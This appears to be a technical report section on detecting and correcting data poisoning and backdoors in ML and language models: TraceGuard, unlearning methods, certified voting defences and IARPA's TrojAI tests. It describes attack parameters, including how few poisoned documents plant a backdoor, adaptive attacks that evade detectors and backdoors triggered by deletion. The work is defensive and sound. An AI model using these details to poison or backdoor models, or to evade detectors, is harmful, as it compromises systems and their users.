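Real poison is likely to be much rarer than 5%. If 100 of 100,000 programs had planted flaws and Semgrep's rates stayed the same, it would find 58 of them and raise about 7,600 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 100 would mark a planted flaw. The other flags may still be worth checking, because a company has reason to remove insecure code even if nobody planted it. Semgrep needs no model training, and Improta recommends it as a first stage despite its misses.

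Attackers can also disguise flaws in code so that scanners miss them. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) cites an attack that evades Semgrep, four other analysers and human reviewers, and it proposes scanning the trained model instead.

### TraceGuard: combining several weak signals

The simplest filter for captioned images, CLIPScore, removes pairs whose image and caption do not match, but an attacker can write matching captions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the fact that a small number of poisoned pairs can affect a model only if they push it in the same direction. Each pair may look plausible, but the pairs are likely to share something, such as a phrase or an unusual link between one kind of picture and one kind of text.

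TraceGuard uses CLIP, an existing model, to turn every image and caption into an embedding. It then computes six features for each pair:

| Feature | How TraceGuard computes it | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Find the ten most similar images and average the similarity of their captions to this caption | low |
| Text-to-image support | Find the ten most similar captions and average the similarity of their images to this image | low |
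| Neighbour disagreement | Move to similar images and then to similar captions, do the same in reverse order, and compare where the two routes lead | high |
| Support gap | Measure how much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium than in the one used to find them | high |
| Phrase frequency | Find the short phrase in the caption that occurs most often in the whole dataset | high |
| Erasure gain | Delete one phrase at a time and record the largest rise in image-to-text support | high |

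For example, if a photograph of a boat has the caption "a red bicycle", the most similar images will mostly show boats and have captions about boats, so the image-to-text support will be low. An honest mistake or an unusual but correct caption can also produce low support, so TraceGuard looks for pairs that stand out in several ways.

It uses the six features to rank the pairs in five ways. The first ranking combines the two support features, the second uses neighbour disagreement alone, the third combines erasure gain with phrase frequency, and the fourth combines erasure gain with the support gap. The fifth ranks each pair by whichever feature makes it look most suspicious. A pair's agreement count a is the number of rankings that place it in the top 10%.

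Next, TraceGuard picks the ranking whose top pairs have the most support from the others and decides how far down it to cut. For each candidate share p, from 1% to 70% of the data, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average agreement count above the cut minus the average below it. It considers only shares with a contrast of at least 1 and chooses the one with the highest value of

p · (c − 2)

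The contrasts might look like this:

| Share above the cut | Contrast | p · (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.08 |

TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 5% of pairs, then checks whether many of them share phrases that are uncommon in the rest of the data. If they do, it can instead select every pair that contains those phrases, including pairs below the cutoff. If a feature's values drop sharply after a small group at the top, it can also narrow the selection to that group. It then removes the pairs in the alternative selection with the highest contrast, or those in the original selection if no alternative qualifies.

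### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks against models that match, search for or describe images. They compared it with CLIPScore and two other filters. VDC uses a vision-language model to judge whether the text fits the picture, and Detect-CLIP looks for pairs with unusual neighbourhoods. The averages were:

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
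| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poison in every attack. Against models trained on the filtered data, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% of the time in 17. For three of the attacks, Li and colleagues also tried removing the same number of examples at random. This had little effect, so the benefit came from which examples TraceGuard removed.

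High recall was not always enough to stop an attack. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing all the poison reduced the rate to 1.55%, so the remaining 9% kept the attack working.

The main results also depend heavily on the model that produces the embeddings. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other models, keeping TraceGuard's settings the same. Average recall over the 19 attacks was 72%, 67%, 63% and 28%. For one attack, BadCLIP++, recall fell from 100% to 1% with a closely related version of CLIP. A company that does not know the attack cannot tell which embedding model would reveal it.

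TraceGuard's detection rate also depends on the amount of poison, but not in a regular way. In the main test, it found all the BadCLIP++ poison, which was only about 0.3% of the data. In new samples with different poison rates, it found none of the poison at the four rates tested between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. At a poison rate of 20%, it found all the poison.

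Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. For two attacks, varying the wording of the captions hid none of the poison, and the success rate after filtering was at most 9%. Altering the images as well sometimes hid the poison but weakened the attack. With four caption wordings, for instance, recall on BadCLIP++ fell to 1%, while the success rate without any defence fell from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that a strong attack leaves traces. The exception was a third attack, for which using two wordings cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 13% without making the attack less successful.

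TraceGuard also removes data when there is no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of three clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. Some loss is unavoidable because the removal rule selects the top 1% even when no share reaches the required contrast. Like the spectral signature method, TraceGuard cannot report that a dataset is clean.

The losses in the mixture were also uneven. TraceGuard removed 41% of the examples from one clean source and 6% from another. A company that combines data from several suppliers could lose much of an honest supplier's data because the captions differ in style from the others. Li and colleagues caution that a removal does not prove that a contributor acted maliciously.

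TraceGuard is practical for a company with suitable hardware, since it does not require training the final model. On machines with Nvidia H100 graphics cards, it processed about 100,000 pairs in roughly half an hour to an hour, and the largest dataset, with almost 600,000 pairs, in three to four hours. Having a reviewer check the flagged pairs to recover the clean ones would take far longer. In the main BadCLIP++ test, TraceGuard removed about 5,000 of 100,000 pairs, but only about 300 of those were poisoned, so the reviewer would have to look through roughly 16 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

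## Correcting the data and the model after a detection

Once a detector has flagged examples, the company may need to correct both the dataset and any model already trained on it. It can quarantine, delete, relabel or rewrite the flagged examples. To correct the model, it can train a new one, go back to an earlier version, or try machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data.

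### Quarantine, deletion, relabelling and rewriting

Quarantine keeps examples out of training without destroying them. The bank would move the flagged payments to a store that few employees can edit, record the detector's version and score beside each one, and block them from every training job until someone has reviewed them. To do this, the bank needs an identifier that stays with each payment through every copy and cleaning step. Without one, a payment removed from the main table may remain in a backup or a table of computed features, and a later training run may load it again. Quarantine also fails if nobody does the review, because payments flagged by mistake then never return to the training data.

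Deleting the data is simpler than quarantining it, but it destroys evidence. SAGE needs a few confirmed poisoned examples to find the rest, and most unlearning methods start from known poisoned examples too. The bank should therefore quarantine the data first and delete it only after the investigation. It should also record what it removed and why, so that it can trace the effects of a mistake.

Relabelling suits examples whose content is genuine but whose label is false. A reviewer checks the original evidence, such as the customer's dispute, and enters the correct label. The bank needs to have kept that evidence, along with the old label and the name of whoever entered it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that corrected data is often unobtainable. Relabelling does nothing against a clean-label attack. A model trained on the poisoned data may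 also suggest the same false labels again.

Relabelling poisoned records, where possible, can achieve more than deleting them. Suppose an attacker got 1,000 fraudulent payments that contain a trigger labelled as legitimate, and the detector finds 700 of them. If the bank deletes those 700, the remaining 300 payments with the trigger are all labelled legitimate. If it relabels them, 70% of the payments with the trigger are labelled fraudulent, and the model will probably learn to treat the trigger as a sign of fraud.

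Rewriting keeps an example but changes its form. This removes triggers made of odd strings but leaves most fluent false claims in place, as Graf and colleagues found with web text. The company needs to store the original and record which model and instructions produced the new version, so that it can redo the rewrite if it introduces errors.

### How much poison a first deletion leaves

If a dataset contains N poisoned examples and the detector has recall r, deleting everything it flags leaves

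N · (1 − r)

poisoned examples. For 1,000 poisoned documents, the results compare with Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments as follows:

| Recall | Poisoned documents left | Did that number produce a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | yes |
| 70% | 300 | not tested, but 250 did |
| 75% | 250 | yes |
| 80% | 200 | not tested |
| 90% | 100 | no |

A developer who deletes 700 of the 1,000 documents and retrains the model may therefore end up with the same backdoor. At 80% recall, 200 documents remain and the outcome is uncertain, because 250 sufficed for one simple attack but fewer might also work. Even 90% recall, which leaves 100, is not a safe target, since fewer than 100 examples were enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. An attacker who expects the detector to catch 80% can also submit 1,250 documents so that 250 remain.

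Goel and colleagues measured how leftover poison affects image classifiers. They put a small white patch on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, gave those images a false label, and retrained from scratch after removing different shares of the poisoned images. Retraining did not help when they removed less than 80% of them. Removing 80% left only about 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the data, but still did not eliminate the backdoor.

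When the team instead swapped labels between cats and dogs, without a trigger, retraining helped more as they removed more of the wrong labels. A company cleaning up ordinary errors can therefore expect some benefit from a partial cleanup, but with a backdoor it may see none until it has found nearly all the poisoned data.

Running a second detector can help. If it caught 70% of the 300 poisoned documents that the first one missed, 90 would remain, but documents that evaded the first detector may also be harder for the second to find. Another approach, which works only after someone has noticed the harm, is to trace it back to the training data that caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one input that the finished model gets wrong because of the attack. It finds the training examples responsible using influence functions, which estimate how much each example contributed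 to a prediction, and then retrains the model without them. The bank could start from a fraudulent payment that its classifier approved and a customer later disputed.

### Going back to an earlier version

In a rollback, the bank works out when the first suspect payment arrived, puts the last model trained before that date back into service, and trains a replacement on corrected data. To do this, the bank needs dated copies of its data, models, cleaning scripts and settings, and provenance records that show when each row arrived. Until the replacement is ready, the old model will miss recent kinds of fraud. The rollback fails if the attack began earlier than the bank thinks, or if the bank built its model on a downloaded checkpoint that already contained the backdoor.

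A developer of a large model would rather resume training from a checkpoint than start again. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model, from its halfway point. They could reproduce the original procedure because Pythia's developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states, which are running values used to calculate the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. A developer who had saved only the parameters could not resume training in exactly the same way.

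Resuming from a checkpoint saves little if the poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data. On average, the first of n randomly placed documents appears after 1/(n + 1) of the training. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so almost every checkpoint is already poisoned, and one from the halfway point would have been trained on about 125 of them. A checkpoint is much more useful if the poison arrived late, for example in the fine-tuning data.

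The developer could also keep the current model and continue training it on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps with Pythia models that had learned to switch to German after a trigger. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, and its speed of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. They think clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but a developer can't calculate from their results how much would be enough.

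### Unlearning when the company knows all the poison

Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly to let companies honour requests to delete personal data without retraining their models from scratch. Many methods train the model further on the data it should keep, train it to stop giving its current answers on the data it should forget, or do both. To use these methods, a company needs the trained model, the examples to forget and usually the rest of the training data.

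In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method removed the poison completely.

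One of their attacks aimed to lower general accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, and the corrections changed it as follows:

| Correction | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which alternates between forgetting and preserving | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 43.3% |
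| Pushing the model away from the poisoned examples' labels | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison, with the same amount of computation | 89.2% |

Two unlearning methods recovered most of the lost accuracy, but retraining with the same budget did better. The last unlearning method in the table reduced the model's accuracy to chance level for ten classes.

Further training on the remaining data was much less effective against Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack that targets chosen images. It preserved the model's accuracy but did little to stop the attack. Pushing the model away from the poisoned labels weakened the attack but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples change a model much more than the same number of ordinary ones, so a method with a small compute budget cannot undo the change. *MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark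 that also assumes the company has identified all the poisoned data, found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

### Unlearning when the company knows only part of the poison

A company that had identified every poisoned example could simply retrain without them. Unlearning would be more valuable if it could remove the effect of poison that the detector missed, which retraining cannot do. In Goel and colleagues' tests, one method managed this for a backdoor. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) works in three steps:

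1. Measure how strongly each of the model's parameters affects its results on the known poison, and how strongly it affects its results on the remaining data.
2. Divide the first figure by the second.
3. Shrink the parameters for which this ratio is above a threshold.

SSD does not train on the remaining data, so the poison still hidden there cannot restore the backdoor. It corrected the model's answers to images with the trigger even when the team had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. But accuracy on other images fell by 8.9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

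SSD did not help at all with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, some with ratios of around 800, while no ratio for the swapped labels reached 200. SSD probably failed because the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many parameters, leaving no small group to shrink.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modifies SSD and reduces the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Its method shrinks more and more parameters until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known poison. The method still relies on the poison's effect being concentrated in a few places in the model.

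*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to handle both kinds of corruption. REM first adds spare parameters to the model. It then uses the known poison to push the original parameters away from the false labels, which also reduces the model's general accuracy. To restore accuracy, REM trains the enlarged model on all the data. During training, all the known poison passes through the same part of the spare parameters, while each remaining example passes through a random part. The spare parameters are meant to absorb what the model learns from the undiscovered poison, and REM discards them after training.

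The team corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random false labels, swapped labels or a backdoor, and identified between 10% and 100% of them to each method. These are the averages over all the settings:

| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
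| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM corrected far more images than retraining did, without reducing accuracy on clean images. In a backdoor test where REM was given half of the poisoned images, the share of poisoned images that received the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected by chance. Results were similar with a different type of network and photos of house numbers. REM is the best published answer to the failures that Goel and colleagues found, but the evidence comes from small image classifiers and simple attacks, so a company with a language model or a table of payments could not assume the same benefit.

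The bank's classifier may be easier to correct in one respect. It has only two classes, so when it moves away from a false label, it can only move towards the correct one. Goel and colleagues also tested a two-class model, which decides whether a medical scan shows cancerous tissue. SCRUB had failed against the backdoor in the photo datasets, but it performed well on the scans even when the researchers had identified only a small part of the poison.

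Goel et al. and Schoepf et al. assumed that every example they chose to unlearn was corrupted, but a detector can also flag clean examples. In the first section's example, 99 of the 179 flagged payments were clean, and unlearning all 179 would also push the model away from correct answers. Goel et al. further assumed that the known poison was a random sample of all the poison. A detector tends to find the most conspicuous examples, which may differ from those it misses. Checking a random sample of the training data by hand would give a better starting set, but the reviewer would need to read a great many examples to find a few dozen poisoned ones.

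The bank would also have trouble telling whether unlearning had worked, since it may not know the trigger or the correct labels. Goel and colleagues chose each method's settings by giving equal weight to its accuracy on validation data and the share of known poisoned examples whose predicted class changed. That share can be high even if the new predictions are also wrong.

Removing data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who submits poison along with examples that hide its effect, then asks the company to delete those examples. In tests with several unlearning algorithms, *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) demonstrated a clean-label backdoor of this kind that stayed dormant until unlearning. A company should therefore repeat its security tests after removing any data, including data deleted at a customer's request.

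### What deletion does to rare but legitimate groups

Removing clean examples can make the model worse for some people without changing its overall accuracy much. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) evaluated several defences in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* and found that many increased resistance to poisoning but reduced fairness between groups.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang et al., 2025) measured the damage caused by EPIC, the defence that drops examples with isolated gradients, on two image datasets with known rare groups. In Waterbirds, few of the water birds appear against a land background. In CelebA, which contains celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, few of the men are blond. EPIC removed the rarest group at about the same rate as the poison, and common groups much less often.

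The team compared ordinary EPIC with a version that they prevented from removing any rare examples. The table gives the accuracy on whichever group the model handled worst, and then the accuracy on the whole test set:

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, rare examples kept | Worst group, ordinary EPIC | Overall, rare examples kept | Overall, ordinary EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
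| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, Witches' Brew | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the Waterbirds results varied so much between runs that the differences there could be due to chance. The CelebA result is much clearer, with accuracy on the worst group falling by 14.3 percentage points while overall accuracy rose slightly.

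Rare groups are at risk because they share the properties that many detectors look for. Like a small amount of poison, they provide few examples, are hard for a model to learn, and require it to adjust in an unusual direction to fit them. At the bank, the payments of a sailor who uses her card in three countries in a week might look as unusual as an attacker's. Detectors that compare data with a trusted set can make the same mistake because a small set may not contain any sailors. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect this problem in such detectors and suggest a trusted set that covers every group, although they acknowledge that collecting one may be difficult.

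Overall accuracy is a poor way to notice the damage. If a group makes up 1% of the test payments and accuracy on it falls by 14.3 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points.

Repairing a model by giving difficult examples more weight in training also strengthens any poison that remains. Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on rare groups, trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats those examples more often when training a second. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran it on poisoned CelebA data, it selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the team stopped the method from repeating the poison. Combining the method with EPIC did not solve the problem, because removing enough data to stop the attack left too few rare examples to benefit from the extra weight, while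 removing less left enough poison for the extra weight to strengthen the attack.

Before deleting anything, the bank can look for this damage by calculating what share of each group of payments the detector has flagged, grouping them by country, type of merchant or age of account, for example. If the detector flags 1% of all payments but 40% of those from one country, a reviewer should check a sample with the customers. After retraining, the bank can compare the old and new models' accuracy for each group on payments it has verified. This requires enough verified payments in every group, and the bank can check only the groups that its records identify.

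## Measuring resistance to poisoning when a model is tested

A model can be accurate for every group of customers and still contain a backdoor, so a release test for poisoning must measure more than accuracy. The company can poison a copy of its own data and see how the resulting model behaves, train its model in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee about resistance to poisoning, or scan the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Detectors that inspect data cannot replace these tests, because the model may have learned from poisoned data they missed.

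### Malware detectors with steady scores

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, showed in May how little an ordinary test can reveal. They took real Windows malware and disguised it with automatic tools, which change a file to get it past an existing detector while aiming to keep the program working. They then trained new detectors on data that included some of these files. For each of two malware collections they trained 99 detectors. Disguised files made up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data, and the share of them falsely labelled benign ranged from none to all. These are two results from one collection:

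| Training data | Disguised malware that evades the detector | F1 on ordinary test files |
|---|---|---|
| No disguised files | 26.1% | 0.9960 |
| 0.5% disguised files, all labelled benign | 92.8% | 0.9960 |

The F1-score did not change because the ordinary test files included no disguised malware. The lowest F1-score among the 99 detectors for this collection was 0.9890. A test on disguised files that the team had kept out of training revealed the problem immediately.

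Many companies would probably see a smaller increase. This collection covered only 17 malware families, and a detector trained on it without any poison found 27.5% of the malware in the other, more varied collection. In that more varied collection, 72.9% of the disguised files evaded the detector before any poisoning, which left less room for an increase.

By contrast, when all the disguised files were correctly labeled "malicious", the new detectors generally caught more of them than the baseline did. A company that produces attack examples for a test can therefore also train on some of them, if it keeps others for testing.

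### Poisoning a copy of the data

A simulated poisoning test extends this idea to the whole pipeline. The bank would copy a week's data, add payments that carry a trigger and a false label, and run the copy through its usual cleaning, detection and training. It would then measure the attack success rate on confirmed frauds with the trigger added. It would also need to train a comparison model on the unpoisoned copy, because even that model will approve some of these frauds.

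The bank might try 50, 250 and 1,000 poisoned payments, with three training runs for each amount and three without poison. At three hours a run, testing one attack takes 36 hours. The number of test payments matters too. If the model approves none of 200 payments with the trigger, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

The bank cannot infer its model's resistance from tests on someone else's data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacks aimed to raise the overall error by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rose by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, about nine points on photos of dogs and fish,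 and more than 30 on the Enron collection of emails. On any one dataset, the four attacks mostly raised the error by similar amounts, so the damage depended far more on the dataset than on the attack.

Suya and colleagues then asked whether the digits were truly robust or whether nobody had yet found the right attack. They proved that a linear classifier can resist even the best possible attack of this type on simplified data that follows bell curves. This requires the two classes to lie far apart, the examples within each class to vary little, and the attacker to be limited to a narrow range of values. The same properties largely explained the differences in robustness between the real datasets. The benefit of a narrow range gives the bank a reason to enforce strict limits on each field, although the proof concerns general damage and not backdoors.

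A low error rate before the attack was not a reliable sign of robustness. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the classifier's boundary, which are the hardest to classify, and the attacks still raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

If the bank's pipeline passes, the release team can conclude that it would have withstood those attacks, in those amounts, on similar data. The model awaiting release could still be poisoned, since the test was done on different models. A pass also doesn't cover other attacks, so the bank should include at least one designed around its own defences, like the attacks of Koh and colleagues. A failure is easier to interpret because it shows that an attack works.

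### A guarantee from many small models

Partition-and-vote training can limit the effect of attacks nobody has thought of. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the class that most of the models choose. Each training example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing one example can change at most one vote.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the best-known version, Deep Partition Aggregation. Its certificate, written in votes, is

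changes tolerated = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winning class, n₂ is the number for a rival, and t is 1 if that rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. With several rivals, the certificate uses the one with the largest n₂ + t. The division by two is there because a model that switches sides takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the rival.

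Suppose 150 of 250 models vote for one class, 70 for the runner-up and 30 for other classes. If the leading class would win a tie, the answer is certain to stay the same after up to (150 − 70) / 2 = 40 changes. If the runner-up would win a tie, the limit is 39, because (150 − 70 − 1) / 2 = 39.5, which is rounded down.

A change here means one example added or removed. An edited example counts as two changes, since the method assigns examples to parts by their content and the edited version may go to a different part. A result of 40 therefore covers only 20 edited examples. The bank could improve on this by assigning all of an account's payments to the same model. Corrupting any number of one account's payments could then change only one vote, and a result of 40 would cover 40 accounts.

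The guarantee is expensive in accuracy. Wang and Feizi tested it on ImageNet, with 1.28 million small training images in 1,000 classes. They made each model narrower as the number of models grew, to save computation:

| Models | Accuracy | True class among the top 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
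| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Training took less time than for a single large model, but classification with 16 models took almost six times as long. Accuracy fell by about two-thirds, and the guarantee gained can never cover more than eight changes. Accuracy fell much less on the easier task of including the true class among 100 guesses, so a classifier with only two classes might also lose less.

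Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by finding out how many examples a model needs to reach acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number. If 4,000 payments were enough, the bank's million weekly payments would allow 250 models. With a fraud rate of 1%, each would learn from only about 40 frauds, so the bank would have to check that 4,000 payments are enough.

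Certifying an answer against 250 added examples, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' simplest backdoor, would take at least 500 models that all agreed. In practice, voting often withstands more poison than the certificate covers, though this extra protection isn't guaranteed. In Wang and Feizi's experiments, voting reduced attack success rates with 32 to 64 poisoned images that carried a large black square, and with 1,281 to 3,843 that carried a single black pixel. They found that the same percentage of poison often does less damage in a smaller dataset. Splitting the data leaves each model with only a few poisoned examples, often too few for it to learn the backdoor.

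Several variants improve the trade-off. Run-Off Election adds a second round of voting to certify the answer against more changes. Temporal Aggregation, which would suit weekly retraining, divides the data by date and guarantees the answer against attacks that start too late or end too soon. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is correct, better voting can add little more, and a larger guarantee has to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

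A release team could report, for example, that 80% of its test payments have certificates of at least 20. For those payments, it could conclude that up to 20 added or removed examples have not changed the answer. The certificate only guarantees that the answer matches what the clean data would have produced, which may itself be wrong. Backdoors are harder to cover in a release test because each certificate applies to a single input, and the team cannot count votes on payments with a trigger it doesn't know.

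### How many labels would flip one decision

A company that uses a linear classifier can also estimate, without changing how it trains the model, how many false labels would reverse a particular decision. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, imagine a loan applicant who tampers with past labels so that a lender's model will approve him. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the chosen input the desired answer. In one of their examples, changing two of 1,404 labels made a classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

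The exact number is hard to find. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether it lies below a given limit is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them. They turn the points and links into training examples so that choosing points amounts to choosing which labels to change. A fast method for choosing the labels would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

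The tool RobustRange computes lower and upper bounds on the number instead. For a lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, finds the exact number for each, and adds them up. The sum can't exceed the true number, because a classifier that works for the whole dataset must also work for every part. For an upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the desired label, trains a classifier, and counts the original labels that the classifier gets wrong.

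The team ran RobustRange on 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. They also changed the labels behind each upper bound, trained a new classifier, and checked whether it gave the desired answer. These are averages for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | New classifier gave the desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 0s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
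| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Tweets, as word counts | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |

In 11 of the 15 datasets, the lower bound averaged less than one label, so it guarantees almost nothing for most inputs. The gap between the bounds is also very wide. In the census data, the lower bound was zero for most people but above 500 for 5%.

A high lower bound can also be misleading. When classes overlap, a real model can change its answer after far fewer label changes than the bound, because Gupta and colleagues' definition requires the classifier to fit every label. Suppose 100 past borrowers had identical details, and 51 repaid while 49 defaulted. A model would predict that an identical applicant will repay. Changing two labels reverses the majority and probably the prediction. Under the definition, however, 51 labels must change, because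 a classifier that predicts default for this applicant fits the data only if all 100 labels are "default".

The upper bound is more useful because it comes with a list of labels to recheck. If changing two labels could have reversed a disputed loan decision, a reviewer can look up both records. Computing each bound took less than four minutes per decision on average, which is practical for disputed cases but not for every payment. The lower-bound method applies only to linear classifiers.

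### TrojAI's hidden tests

A company that downloads or buys a finished model may be unable to examine its training data or retrain it. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI for this situation. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), calls a backdoor a Trojan.

The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans, for tasks that included image recognition, language, game-like control problems and malware detection. The largest had 9 billion parameters. In each round, research teams received some of the models to develop detectors, which they submitted as software packages. NIST ran these on hidden models on its own machines without internet access, so teams could not study the test models by hand and adjust their answers.

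The main score in later rounds was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen Trojan model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Weight analysis, one of two methods that most of the teams' detectors used, looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. The team calculates statistics for each layer, such as averages and measures of spread, and trains a simple classifier on models that it knows to be clean or poisoned. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so some teams sorted the parameters first. The method is fast and worked best on small models, but the traces of poisoning became too faint in large ones. It also worked better when the team had the original model that the attacker had fine-tuned, because the team could then examine only the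 differences between the two models.

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches backwards from a suspected misbehaviour for an input change that produces it. For an image classifier, this might be a small patch that makes the model put any picture in the same class. The search takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

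The hidden tests were necessary because detectors often overfitted. In one image round, a team's early entries did very well on the models it had received and poorly on the hidden ones. Its results on the hidden models improved once it accepted worse results on the models it had received. NIST kept another set of models to check whether teams were learning about the hidden test through repeated submissions, and found no sign of this in the entries it examined.

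NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three, and several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's later entries transferred better. Adapting a detector from one domain to another, such as from images to text, required substantial new work. Many detectors still worked when the network design or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. A company that changes its training settings may therefore need to recalibrate its detector.

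Clean models also set off false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural Trojans. Finding one reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. The organisers trained their models to be accurate and hard to fool so that ordinary errors would not look like Trojans. A company's own models may be less carefully trained and so cause more false alarms.

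Weak backdoors were also harder to detect. In a round on large language models, four teams scored a perfect 1.0, though on only 12 hidden models, and all the Trojans in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable Trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, weaker Trojans had lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with one that works only occasionally.

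TrojAI also tested repairs, scoring them by

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.85. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best repair for language models scored 0.52, and the Trojans still worked 66% of the time on average. A company can calculate this score only for a backdoor whose trigger it knows, so it is most useful in simulated tests.

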